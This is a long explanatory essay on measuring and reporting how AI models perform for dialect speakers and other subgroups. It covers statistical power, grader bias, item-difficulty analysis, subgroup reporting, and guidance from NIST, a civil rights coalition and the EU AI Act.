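If 9% of the items change, detecting a three-point loss takes about 780 items and detecting a one-point loss takes about 7,060. With 200 items, a loss must be nearly six points to be detected. A report of "no significant difference" on 200 items should therefore include the confidence interval, so that readers can see how large a loss the test might have missed.

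These calculations assume that the items are independent, which may not be true if a few people write all the variants. Lin and colleagues' 13 writers produced 1,216 rewrites, about 94 each, so one writer with an unclear style could affect many items. Kotawala found a similar problem on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Among the ten best models, four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the ranking were too small for the benchmark to detect reliably, and the number rose to six after allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject. An evaluator can allow for similarities between items by the same writer in the same way.

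Testing many conventions makes false alarms more likely. If an evaluator tests 20 harmless changes at the 0.05 level, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. *A, B, C, or Stable?* made 36 comparisons on each benchmark and used Holm's correction. This compares the smallest p-value (the probability of getting a difference that large by chance) with 0.05/36, the next smallest with 0.05/35, and so on until one misses its threshold. The AAE result above, with a p-value of 0.0016, would just miss the first threshold of 0.0014. An evaluator who cares most about AAE should say so before seeing any results, so that 35 less important comparisons don't make the threshold for AAE stricter.

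Even a significant average loss can come mostly from one type of problem. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 11.6 points when problems were written in African American English (AAE). Their figures imply that about 80% of this loss came from 240 planning problems, on which accuracy fell from 78% to 31%. On the other 976 items, the loss was only about three points. When the prompt told the model to think step by step, the loss on the planning problems shrank to ten points. GPT-4o is an old model, but its results still show why reports should give the loss for each type of problem, since the 11.6-point average described neither type well.

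### Does the grader treat both versions alike?

In the housing example, a person or program decides whether each written answer matches the key. Suppose dialect makes no difference to the model, and it gets 880 items right in both versions. If an automated grader wrongly rejects 3% of the correct answers to the AAE questions but none in the other version, the measured loss will be 2.6 points. McNemar's test can't separate grading errors from wrong answers, so it would count this loss as a real difference.

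The method for finding biased items has a counterpart for graders called *differential rater functioning*. It checks whether a grader is stricter with one group or condition than with another when the work is equally good. *Rating the Raters* (2026) tested nine models on ten questions about how hateful a comment was. In 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, the model departed significantly from its usual pattern. Reversing the question order also made most of the models less likely to call a comment hateful. If question order can affect a grader's marks, it seems reasonable to check whether dialect does too.

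Evaluators can check for grader bias by having AAE speakers rewrite a few hundred answers in AAE without changing the content, then seeing whether the grader gives both versions the same mark. People should also mark a sample of answers to each version of the questions without knowing which version the model saw. Using a second model to check the grader may not help, since both could have the same bias. Oh and colleagues found model judges unsatisfactory for evaluating dialect text, even when given human annotations for reference. Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid the problem, but they don't reflect how tenants write to a housing office.

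### Which items shift?

An evaluator with results from many models can estimate how much harder each item becomes. The simplest method is the *one-parameter response model*, also called the Rasch model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. If they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. If ability is one unit higher than difficulty, the chance is 73%, and if it is one unit lower, 27%.

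Dhar and colleagues used this model to find items that shift when translated. They tested 102 AI models on MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics word problems, and 103 on a translated selection from MMLU. All the models had downloadable weights and fewer than 20 billion parameters. The groups were the same models answering in different languages, whereas a school study compares different people.

The formula contains only the difference between θ and b, so low scores in Swahili could mean either that the models are less able in Swahili or that every item is harder. To put both languages on one scale, Dhar and colleagues used *anchor items*, the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. They assumed that any average change in the anchors was due to the language as a whole, and looked for other items that had changed by more or less than that. If the anchors were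 0.8 units harder in Swahili and another item was 2.0 units harder, that item would have shifted by 1.2 units relative to the anchors.

On MGSM, 48.3% of the items tested had shifted significantly from English, ranging from 34% to 63% across ten languages. On MMLU, the average was 31.8%, ranging from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili. For an item that a model would otherwise get right half the time, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. Part of that average is estimation error, because shifts in both directions count as positive, but the change was about 38 points among items with significant shifts.

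Science questions kept their difficulty ranking in translation better than others did, but science, technology and mathematics also had the highest share of shifted items, at 45.1%, while the humanities had the lowest, at 23.5%. Both findings can be true. If the difficulties of science items are widely spread, an item can become much harder and still keep its place in the ranking. Shifts are also easier to detect on items that some models get right and others get wrong. The stable ranking is therefore no reason to assume that translation leaves the difficulty of science questions unchanged.

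Like the SAT's item checks, the anchors can't reveal a change that affects every item equally. If translation made every item one unit harder, the anchors would be one unit harder too, and no item would seem to have shifted relative to them. Item analysis is useful for finding questions that need repair, but a paired comparison of total scores is better for detecting a loss that affects every question.

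The method also needs many test-takers, so a developer with a single model can't use it, as Federiakin points out. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) adds that the estimates depend on which test-takers the researchers included. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that an item that shifts for a hundred small models may not shift for the most capable ones. The housing office is choosing between only a few models, so its evaluator would do better to read the 60 broken items herself and look for what they have in common.

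### When the groups are families of models

Some items may favour one developer's models over equally capable rivals. In September 2026, Zheng and Yang looked for such items in five benchmarks, using results from between 1,823 and 5,000 models on each (*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*). They compared the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. They estimated each model's abilities without using its family name, then measured how much better or worse each family did on each item than those abilities predicted.

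They kept the half of the items with the smallest differences between model families, while preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty, and ranked the models again. They chose the items using models from half of the owners and ranked the models from the other half, so no model's results affected which items were used to rank it. The table shows how often two models from different families swapped ranks when their original scores were within one percentage point. The last column gives the median result for random halves with the same mix of subjects and difficulty.

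| Benchmark | Items with small family differences | Random items |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, a lead of up to one point did almost nothing to predict which model would be ahead on the selected items. The overall rankings hardly changed, and no family gained on every benchmark. Close pairs within the same family also changed places more often than they did on random items, so differences between families explain only part of the result.

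Zheng and Yang don't claim that the selected items make a fairer test. A model family may do well on certain items because its developer trained it better for those tasks, which would be a real difference in ability. The study also involved no users, so it can't show whether any item favours speakers of a particular dialect. It is still relevant to a buyer choosing between models with similar scores. If model A leads B by half a point in standard English and loses several points in AAE, that lead is a poor reason to choose A.

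### Do real users get their tasks done?

A matched variant can reveal only the convention effects that somebody thought to test. It also uses the same answer key as the original, so it can't show whether that key favours one group. To find these problems, the evaluator needs an outside criterion, meaning a result that matters to users and doesn't depend on the benchmark. For the housing office, that could be whether a tenant submits a valid repair request.

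Benchmark scores may not be a good substitute for such results. Sühr and colleagues argue that a test score means little until researchers have shown that it predicts behaviour, and they cite a study in which tests of sexism, racism and morality did not predict how models behaved in practical tasks. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response by Princeton researchers to draft NIST guidance, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models. It also describes a growing number of field reports in which AI agents did worse in use than on benchmarks. Its own findings are preliminary, and neither source deals specifically with dialect.

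A difference in success rates between AAE speakers and other tenants using the same model may not be a convention effect. One group may have more complicated housing problems, older phones or less time, and any of these could lower its success rate. The office can account for such differences by randomly assigning the tenants in each group to model A or model B. If A trails B by more among AAE speakers than among other tenants, differences in circumstances are a much less likely explanation, because they affect both models equally within each group.

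Tenants should bring their own problems where possible. If the evaluator has to supply tasks, she can use pictures or a spoken conversation, since tenants would probably copy the wording of a written task. She should judge success from the office's records, such as whether a repair request reached the right department with the right address. Satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute because a tenant may be happy with a confident but wrong answer.

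Such a trial has to be large. Suppose AAE speakers complete 70% of their tasks with model A and 80% with the other model, while other tenants complete 80% with either. To have an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point difference among AAE speakers, the office would need about 290 of them for each model. To have the same chance of showing that the gap between the models is larger for AAE speakers than for other tenants, it would need about 540 people in each of the four combinations of group and model, or nearly 2,200 in all. It could use fewer people if each tenant used both models, in random order, for different tasks.

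Even then, the trial would not show whether dialect or something else about AAE speakers' requests caused A's weakness. With the tenants' consent, the office could convert a random half of their AAE messages into standard English before they reach the model. If tenants complete more tasks when their messages are converted, the original wording probably caused some of the failures. AAE speakers would first have to check the conversion program, because losing details could hide the benefit or even reverse it.

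The trial should also record how many messages each tenant sends, how long the task takes, and whether she changes the way she writes. If the office counts only completed tasks, its results won't distinguish an AAE speaker who got her repair request through on the fourth attempt, after switching to standard English, from a neighbour who succeeded on the first.

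## How far can subgroup reporting correct the problem?

*Subgroup reporting* means giving a system's results separately for each group of users or type of input. The housing office, for example, could publish separate scores for questions in standard English and in African American English (AAE). AI researchers usually call this *disaggregated evaluation*. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) sets out the choices it involves, but the practice is older. Researchers have reported the accuracy of face recognition by race, gender and age since the early 2000s, and the US Food and Drug Administration requires the same breakdown for clinical trials.

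An overall score can hide a complete failure on one group. Barocas and colleagues imagine a test with 90 items from one group and 10 from another. A system that gets all 10 of the smaller group's items wrong can still score 90%.

Errors for different groups can also cancel out. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that predicts how people will answer a survey question. In one half of the population 80% choose the first option and in the other half 20% do, but the model predicts the reverse. Its prediction for the whole population is 50%, which is correct, although its prediction for each half is off by 60 points.

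Separate results would expose both failures, but only if somebody has picked the right groups and collected enough items for each.

### People or inputs?

A row labelled "AAE" could cover messages written in AAE or messages from people who speak it. The two differ because some AAE speakers switch to standard English when they write to a chatbot.

If the rows in a subgroup report are types of input, an evaluator can ask the same questions in each form and compare the answers in pairs, without knowing who the users are. But, as with Chen and colleagues' indirect requests, the results don't show which people lose out.

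If the rows are groups of people, the results reflect every difference between those groups, including their topics and their equipment. The housing office can see whom its system is failing, but not why. Barocas and colleagues describe a test of face recognition by NIST, in which programs more often failed to match two photographs of the same person if that person was Asian. The groups also differed in how much time had passed between the two photographs, which may explain the gap.

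Speech researchers have combined the two approaches by comparing groups of speakers both overall and on the same words. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested how well five commercial speech recognisers transcribed Black and white Americans. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) summarises their finding that the average word error rate (roughly, the share of words the system gets wrong) was almost twice as high for African American speakers. The gap remained when speakers from both groups said the same words, so pronunciation was a more likely cause than vocabulary or grammar.

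### Three ways to combine the rows

Someone choosing a model usually wants a single number, which can be calculated from the same table in several ways. The *overall average* weights each group by its share of users, the *equal-weight average* counts every group the same, and the *worst-group score* is the lowest score for any group. In this invented example, each rule picks a different model.

| | Share of users | Model C | Model D | Model E |
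|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 80% | 90% | 87% | 82% |
| AAE | 15% | 84% | 86% | 80% |
| English as a second language | 5% | 70% | 76% | 79% |
| **Overall average** | | **88.1%** | 86.3% | 81.6% |
| **Equal-weight average** | | 81.3% | **83.0%** | 80.3% |
| **Worst-group score** | | 70% | 76% | **79%** |

The overall average estimates how likely the model is to get the next request right. It is the natural choice for an office that wants as many correct answers as possible, and it favours the majority for that reason. In the earlier example, model A had a higher overall average than model B when one user in ten wrote in AAE.

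The equal-weight average describes how well the model does for a typical group, whatever the group's size. But it depends on how the evaluator draws the groups. If she splits the second-language users into four groups by first language, and each new group has the same scores as the original one, E overtakes D by 79.7% to 79.5%, even though no user's answers have changed.

The worst-group score shows how poorly the model performs for the people it serves least well. This matters most when a failure is serious, such as a missed deadline for an eviction appeal. But the score leaves out everyone else. Choosing E over D raises the score for 5% of users by three points and lowers it for the other 95% by five or six.

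Users can also set the weights themselves. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people choose which categories of prompt matter to them and see the ranking change. None of the eight Claude models in their data was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for processing and analysing data.

Sometimes the choice of rule makes no difference. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports how accurately two voice models answered spoken questions:

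| Accent | gpt-realtime-2 | gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin | 88.1% | 89.8% |

Gemini leads in every row, so it has the higher score under any weighting. Both models still do worse for speakers with a Mandarin accent, and that gap is easy to underestimate. Barocas and colleagues cite a NIST warning that readers stop noticing differences between numbers close to 100%. The fall in accuracy from 93.8% to 88.1% is a rise in the error rate from 6.2% to 11.9%, so Mandarin-accented speakers get almost twice as many wrong answers.

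### How many items does each group need?

A benchmark with plenty of items overall may have very few for each group. If n is the number of items and p is the share the model answers correctly, the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model scores 85% on 100 items, the margin of error is 7 points either way, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 92%. Halving that margin takes four times as many items.

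Comparing two groups takes more items still, because both scores are uncertain. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between separate samples, the evaluator needs

items per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To detect a fall from 90% to 87%, that means

7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.1131) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770

items in each group. Paired testing needs far fewer, but it requires the same questions in both rows. Groups of people who bring their own questions can't provide that.

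Combining characteristics leaves even fewer items for each group. Five dialects, four age bands and two sexes make 40 groups, so a benchmark of 1,000 items would have 25 for each, and the margin of error at 85% accuracy would be 14 points. But evaluators sometimes need these combinations. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study of programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, found higher error rates for women with darker skin than for women overall or people with darker skin overall. Separate tables for gender and skin tone would have understated how often the programs misclassified women with darker skin.

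Adding rows to a subgroup table also increases the chance of a false alarm, just as testing more conventions does. Even if the system treats every group alike, twenty comparisons at the 5% significance level will produce one false alarm on average.

The worst-group score is especially vulnerable to chance, because the evaluator picks the lowest score after seeing the results. Suppose a model is 85% accurate for each of 20 groups and the test has 100 items per group. By chance alone, the lowest of the 20 scores will typically be about 78%. If the developer then tries to fix the problem and tests that group again, its score will probably return to about 85%, even if the fix did nothing. An evaluator can avoid this by using one set of items to find the worst group and a fresh set to measure the gap. Barocas and colleagues make a similar distinction between exploratory evaluations, which look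 for possible gaps, and confirmatory ones, which test a specific claim.

### Borrowing from the other groups

Statisticians who need figures for small districts from a national survey face the same shortage, and have developed methods that they describe as borrowing strength. The idea is to combine each group's own score with a prediction based on the other groups:

estimate = w × own score + (1 − w) × predicted score

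w = σ² / (σ² + d)

Here d is the squared standard error of the group's own score, and σ² is the variance of the groups' true scores around their predictions. The fewer items a group has, the larger d is, and the more the group's estimate relies on the prediction rather than on its own score.

Suppose the predicted score is 85% and groups typically differ from their predictions by four points. A model gets 17 of 25 items right for one group, which is 68%. The standard error is 9.3 points, so the weight on the observed score, w, is 16 / (16 + 87), or about 0.16, and the estimate is 82.4%. If the model had scored 68% on 400 items, w would be about 0.75 and the estimate would be 72.3%.

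Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested a more elaborate version on a benchmark with 34 types of task. They sampled a tenth of the questions, about 27 per type, and tried to estimate how well Microsoft's phi-4 model would do on all of them. Because they knew how often earlier models had answered each question correctly, they could adjust a score when the sampled questions were unusually easy or hard, and predict how well phi-4 should do on each type. When estimating the score for one type, they also gave more weight to results from related types.

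The typical error of the estimates fell from 8.2 to 5.9 points. Most of the improvement came from the information about difficulty, and pulling every score towards a common average without it barely helped. So an evaluator who knows nothing useful about her groups except their scores shouldn't expect much from the method.

The groups in this study were types of task, and the method's assumptions are more worrying when the groups are people. The method assumes that errors in the groups' own scores roughly follow a bell curve, which is least reliable for the smallest groups. It also assumes that the prediction suits every group, apart from random differences of a similar size. If the small group that scored 68% really gets much worse service than any other group, the estimate of 82.4% hides most of its disadvantage. A report that uses the method should print each group's own score and number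 of items next to the estimate.

Kawano and colleagues also assume that the evaluator drew the items at random. Companies often don't, because staff tend to review conversations that somebody has complained about or flagged. Kawano and colleagues tested the effect of this on 68,371 chatbot responses that users had rated for satisfaction. They made rejected responses about twice as likely to be sampled as the others. The resulting estimates were biased, and larger samples made them look more certain without correcting the bias.

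### What a subgroup table leaves out

A subgroup table can only report on groups that somebody recorded, even if the test has unlimited items. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for unrecorded groups in medical images in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*. They trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, then used a program to sort the X-rays into 15 groups by the images' appearance and the model's predictions. The model's accuracy was around 90% for most groups but below 60% for some. When they broke the results down by recorded details, such as age, sex and other illnesses, they found no groups with accuracy that low.

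Some of that difference comes from using the model's own predictions to form the groups. In a second dataset, of skin lesions, the program found a group of 738 images on which the model's accuracy was 5%. Only 17 were malignant, so the model must have wrongly flagged nearly all of the harmless ones. Malignant lesions are rare in this dataset, so the images a model flags as malignant are likely to include many false alarms, whether or not the patients have anything else in common. The discovered groups are best treated as leads, because somebody still has to look at the images and work out what they share.

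A table also covers only the tasks in the test. Formal wording hardly affected gpt-5.6-terra's answers to questions about emails but made it much worse at carrying out tasks, so a table based only on the questions would have made the model look suitable for formal writers.

Even a single task can have an incomplete list of possible answers. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) examined programs that name the celebrity in a photograph. Such a program can name only the people on its developer's list. Among the names the researchers could match to an ethnicity, the American company Clarifai's list had 4,861 white celebrities and 534 Black ones. A test that used only celebrities on the list could give equal scores for both groups and miss this difference.

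A flawed answer key can also make a table misleading. If the key for the earlier question about tipping marks "yes" as correct everywhere, a model that tells everyone to tip scores 100% in both the American row and the Japanese row, although its advice is wrong in Tokyo. Barocas and colleagues warn that the results of a disaggregated evaluation are meaningless if the labels are wrong and nobody can tell how. On LMArena, users' votes serve as the key, and they don't always match what a category seems to measure. Jung and colleagues checked mathematics problems for which only one of the two answers was right, and found that voters had chosen it 74% of the time. They relied on two AI models to judge the answers, so the figure is approximate. Still, a separate ranking for mathematics would partly reflect which explanations people liked.

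If every item has the same bias, dividing the items into groups won't reveal it. Suppose an evaluator puts "the user is African American" before half of her questions but writes all of them in standard English. Her table will have a row for African American users, but none of the questions will be in AAE. She could use the results to show that the model ignores the label, but not that it understands the dialect.

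Finally, subgroup results leave out people who have stopped using the system. Barocas and colleagues give the example of face recognition, where one program can identify a face only after another has detected it, so faces that the detector misses drop out of the test. Suppose the detector finds 990 of 1,000 faces in one group and 900 of 1,000 in another, and the second program correctly identifies 95% of those it receives. The table will show 95% for both groups, but the success rates across all 1,000 faces in each group are 94% and 85.5%. A chatbot's records can mislead in the same way if the users it served worst have given up, much as unequal selection hid the effect of class among French students.

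### Does publishing a gap change the system?

Supporters of subgroup reporting expect a published gap to embarrass the developer into fixing it. The best evidence for this comes from *Gender Shades*, by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested programs from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ on photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and named the companies in the published results. In August 2018, researchers repeated the test and added two companies. The table shows the difference in error rate between the groups each program served worst and best.

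| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 points |

Without results for Amazon and Kairos in 2017, we can't tell whether the companies named in the study improved faster than the others. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to the study when they announced their updates, so the study very probably influenced them. Raji and colleagues tested Amazon again in October 2019, after the follow-up had named it as well. Its gap was now 0.5 points, although on a different set of photographs.

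The same test suggests that the improvement was narrow. Raji and colleagues used pictures of 80 celebrities, 20 for each combination of gender and lighter or darker skin. When the programs guessed gender, the gap was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 19.1 points for Clarifai, which nobody had audited publicly. When they guessed age, which no public audit had covered, Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only the tasks that somebody has publicly tested. The age results don't prove this, because there was no earlier measurement to compare them with and the four groups differed in age. But they do show that a small gap on one task doesn't guarantee a small gap on another.

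Publication can also lead a company to drop a feature. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how Twitter used an AI program to crop photographs for previews. Outside researchers and Twitter's own staff both found that the program was more likely to pick out white faces. Twitter stopped using it for most previews and showed the full picture instead.

Speech recognition is a less encouraging case. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, when researchers had already been publishing gaps in error rates between accents for years. In each of eight sets of recordings, it compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points across the sets, and it narrowed significantly over time in only two of them.

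Some newer systems were far worse than older ones for a minority accent, in one case by 65 points. Metzger and colleagues blame the developers' own tests, since only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' technical reports considered a range of accents. A developer who always tests mainstream American English will notice if a new version gets worse at it, but won't notice the same loss for Vietnamese-accented English if that accent isn't in the test. Routine subgroup reporting could prevent such losses without public embarrassment.

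These results show that publishing performance gaps between groups hasn't been enough to close them across the field. They don't show that Koenecke's study failed to change the five systems it tested, because Metzger and colleagues mostly compared native speakers with people who had learned English as a second language, not Black Americans with white Americans, and most of the systems they tested came from other developers.

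Whether disclosure works may depend on who reads it. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) point out that injuries in American mines fell after the operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. They compared 1,901 incidents in which AI caused harm with the risks the companies involved had described to investors. In half of the cases, the company mentioned that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Only 1% of incidents led to a revision that addressed the incident itself. The companies had warned of the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media.

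American law requires these companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would care about, so the pattern isn't surprising. The study measured what companies wrote, not whether they made their systems safer, but it suggests that a gap will get little attention if a report's readers lose nothing by it. A table that shows poor results in AAE is more likely to have an effect if the housing office can cancel the contract than if its only readers are tenants who can't choose another system.

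### The case against a reassuring table

Critics worry that closing the gap between subgroups will be taken as enough reason to use a system. Raji and colleagues noted that several proposed laws would have treated audits like *Gender Shades* as proof that face recognition was safe to use. They argued that an audit can justify stopping a system, but that a good result shouldn't be enough to approve one. The companies made their programs more accurate at sorting people into men and women, for example, but an answer key with only those two categories has no correct answer for someone who is neither. Higher scores for every subgroup don't change those categories and may make them seem more legitimate.

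I find no conflict between this objection and the evidence that publication works.

After a number was published, companies improved it, but critics say it left something out. A poor result in a subgroup table is good evidence of a problem if the sample is large enough, but a good result is much weaker evidence that there isn't one, because there is so much the table can't show.

Treating the two results differently gives developers less reason to allow the test, because they get little credit for good results. Some companies have already made themselves harder to audit. Raji and colleagues report that IBM removed face recognition from its public service in 2019, and that Kairos put its own behind an expensive paywall after the follow-up study. These changes kept some developers from using a flawed product, but also made it harder for outsiders to check systems that business customers might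 still be using.

A closing gap isn't always an improvement either, since it can close while every score falls, as happened with one of the models that Painter and colleagues retrained. Reports should therefore give each group's score before and after a change, as well as the gap between groups. *CIFA* (2026), a method for auditing face analysis, has evaluators retest the same groups after a fix and check whether it has created new gaps.

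### The cost of labelling people

Reporting results by group of people requires someone to decide who belongs to each group. Asking people is usually the most accurate way, but their answers often aren't available. Official records can be wrong, for example about a person's gender. Barocas and colleagues warn that guessing from appearance or behaviour can be inaccurate and can imply that everyone in a group is alike. If the housing office labelled tenants as Black whenever their messages contained AAE grammar, it would miss Black tenants who write in standard English, and the results it reported for Black tenants would actually be for tenants who use AAE grammar.

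Even an accurate label can encourage stereotypes. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI models that stand in for survey respondents can reduce a varied group to a single representative position. A subgroup's row in a results table carries a similar risk, because a score of 85% for AAE speakers may combine people for whom the model works perfectly with people for whom it barely works.

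The privacy risks are greatest for small groups. Raji and colleagues wanted equal numbers of Black and white celebrities, but their source had far fewer pictures of Black people, so a picture of a Black celebrity was twice as likely to end up in the test as one of a white celebrity. Celebrities are at least public figures, whereas IBM built a more diverse set of faces from Flickr photographs, and neither the people who uploaded them nor the people in them had agreed to that use. Barocas and colleagues add that some people may not want systems evaluated on their group at all, whatever the benefits, because a dataset that records who belongs to the group could be used against them.

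Reporting by type of input avoids much of this. The housing office can pay AAE speakers to rewrite its test questions, and it can publish the results without recording any tenant's race. It only needs to know which tenants speak AAE if it wants to find out whether they get their repairs done, and for that it can ask volunteers.

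## What should an evaluation report say, and what do current reports say?

The housing office could fit its results on one page. If it published only "88% correct", outsiders couldn't tell that the score falls when tenants write in African American English (AAE). Researchers have recommended fuller reports since at least 2019, when Mitchell and colleagues proposed the *model card*, a document a developer publishes alongside a model. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) describes a full model card as one that lists the model's possible uses and users, and gives results by demographic group and by combinations of groups.

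Dhar and colleagues think developers who release models quickly may not have time for all this, so they propose a shorter form, the EvalCard. For each benchmark, the developer reports the ability it is meant to measure, the metric, the score without worked examples in the prompt, and any score from a different kind of prompt. The card also lists the languages tested, since a developer can advertise support for a language without testing the model in it.

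The sample card for OLMo 2, a small open model, shows how the model was prompted. It reports a score of 85.1 on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, with eight worked examples in the prompt, but doesn't report a score without examples. Few people include worked examples when they ask for help with a problem. The card's only language entry is "en", which doesn't distinguish between the English of Harlem, Singapore and Edinburgh. It also has no column for a margin of error or for results after rewording. A developer could add these in the footnotes, but the card would count as complete without them.

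### The official advice

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide to benchmark testing, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. As of early December, NIST had listed no final version in its AI news. By then it was taking comments on another draft, open until 22 February 2027, about measuring "uplift", meaning how much AI improves what people can do. Uplift studies need human participants, so they could in principle record which of them benefit.

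NIST's draft best practices advise evaluators to state what they are measuring, how they will use the result, and whether the benchmark measures that ability directly or only something related to it, according to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (2026). The draft also advises them to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft suggests considering results for single items as well as totals. Item-level results would let an outsider read the failed questions and look for a shared convention.

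An evaluator could follow all of this and still miss a convention effect. The draft says that the statistical analysis may not account for the format of the prompt. If the housing office reports 88% with an interval of two points either way, the interval covers random variation in the choice of questions and in the model's answers, but not the effect of a tenant writing in AAE. The true figure for her could therefore lie outside the interval.

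The Princeton researchers want evaluators to report how much scores change when they reword the requests. They found that AI agents often handled technical faults well, such as a service that failed to respond, but could fail when somebody phrased the same instruction differently. Among the models they compared, released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly. Their measure of reliability includes how well a model handles rewording, so a buyer can't assume that a model with a higher score is less sensitive to wording.

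In July, the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The guide builds on NIST's draft and recommends that evaluators define precisely what they are measuring and acknowledge what they have left out. They should also compare automatic grading with human judgement on a representative sample, and record every change they make while tuning the prompts. The guide warns that automatic grading encourages people to test whatever a machine can mark easily. For the housing office, the test might use multiple-choice questions about deposits instead of the rambling messages that tenants send.

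The network wrote its guide for people who use existing evaluations, so the guide doesn't cover building new ones or interpreting results. For example, it gives no advice on how to write African American English (AAE) versions of test questions, or on what a three-point drop in score would mean.

### The civil rights coalition's letter

In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), eighteen organisations led by the National Fair Housing Alliance told NIST in March that the draft gave too little guidance on discrimination. They asked for stricter standards in housing, lending, criminal justice, employment, healthcare, child welfare and education. Under their proposal, evaluators in these fields would report performance separately by *protected class*, a characteristic on which American law forbids discrimination, such as race, religion, sex or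 disability. They would also record whether each benchmark they chose could detect differences in performance between these groups, and monitor the system after release.

NFHA had tried out the draft by testing whether several language models steered home buyers towards particular areas based on their race. It concluded that the most important decisions were the evaluators' initial choices about what to measure. People who checked the raw data by hand also found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed.

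The coalition distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, and only a test for the second would be likely to find a convention effect. It defines the first, *disparate treatment*, as different outputs for identical inputs across protected classes. An evaluator could test for this by sending a model the same request twice, changing only the stated race of the buyer. If both requests were in standard English, a model could pass and still serve AAE writers badly. The second, *disparate impact*, means unequal results, whatever the cause, so a test for it could detect the poorer service. But the evaluator would need to know each user's class, and the result wouldn't show whether wording was responsible. The letter doesn't mention dialect or phrasing.

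NIST can't compel anyone to follow voluntary guidance, even where the coalition uses the word "require". The political climate was also unfavourable. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides from the same month, includes among the institute's tasks revising its AI risk framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity and equity. This makes NIST less likely to recommend reporting results by race or disability, though it doesn't rule it out.

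Writing about model cards, Dhar and colleagues had already published an objection that applies to the coalition's request. Detailed demographic analysis takes developers a lot of time, especially when they release models in quick succession. But Dhar and colleagues also argue that a team able to train a model with billions of parameters can probably afford the computing for a standard set of tests.

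Human work is the greater expense, and the amount depends on the kind of report. AAE speakers need to rewrite a benchmark only once, and every developer can then use their versions, as long as nobody trains a model on them. Reporting results by protected class requires new information about people for each system and each place it is used. The objection is therefore fairly weak against reporting by type of input and stronger against reporting by protected class, which the coalition wants. In housing or lending, the extra work may still be worthwhile, because a system can discriminate in ways unrelated to wording.

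### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has a rule on group performance, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions for use that suppliers must give customers have to include, "when appropriate", the system's performance for the people or groups "on which the system is intended to be used".

Both phrases limit the rule. Suppose a German company uses AI to score job applications. The system is used on the applicants, so the supplier may have to report how well it works for applicants who learned German as adults. The rule less obviously covers a recruiter who types instructions into the system in her second language. "When appropriate" also leaves room for disagreement about which groups need separate results. Dhar and colleagues warn of "compliance washing", in which a developer satisfies a disclosure rule with incomplete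 or selectively positive information.

Another clause in the same article may be more useful for detecting convention effects, and it isn't qualified by "when appropriate". The supplier must state the accuracy customers can expect and the known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. If tests have shown that accuracy drops when applicants write in a regional dialect, the dialect is arguably one of those circumstances. A supplier that has never tested a dialect could say it knew of no such effect, but it would find it harder to argue that the effect was unforeseeable.

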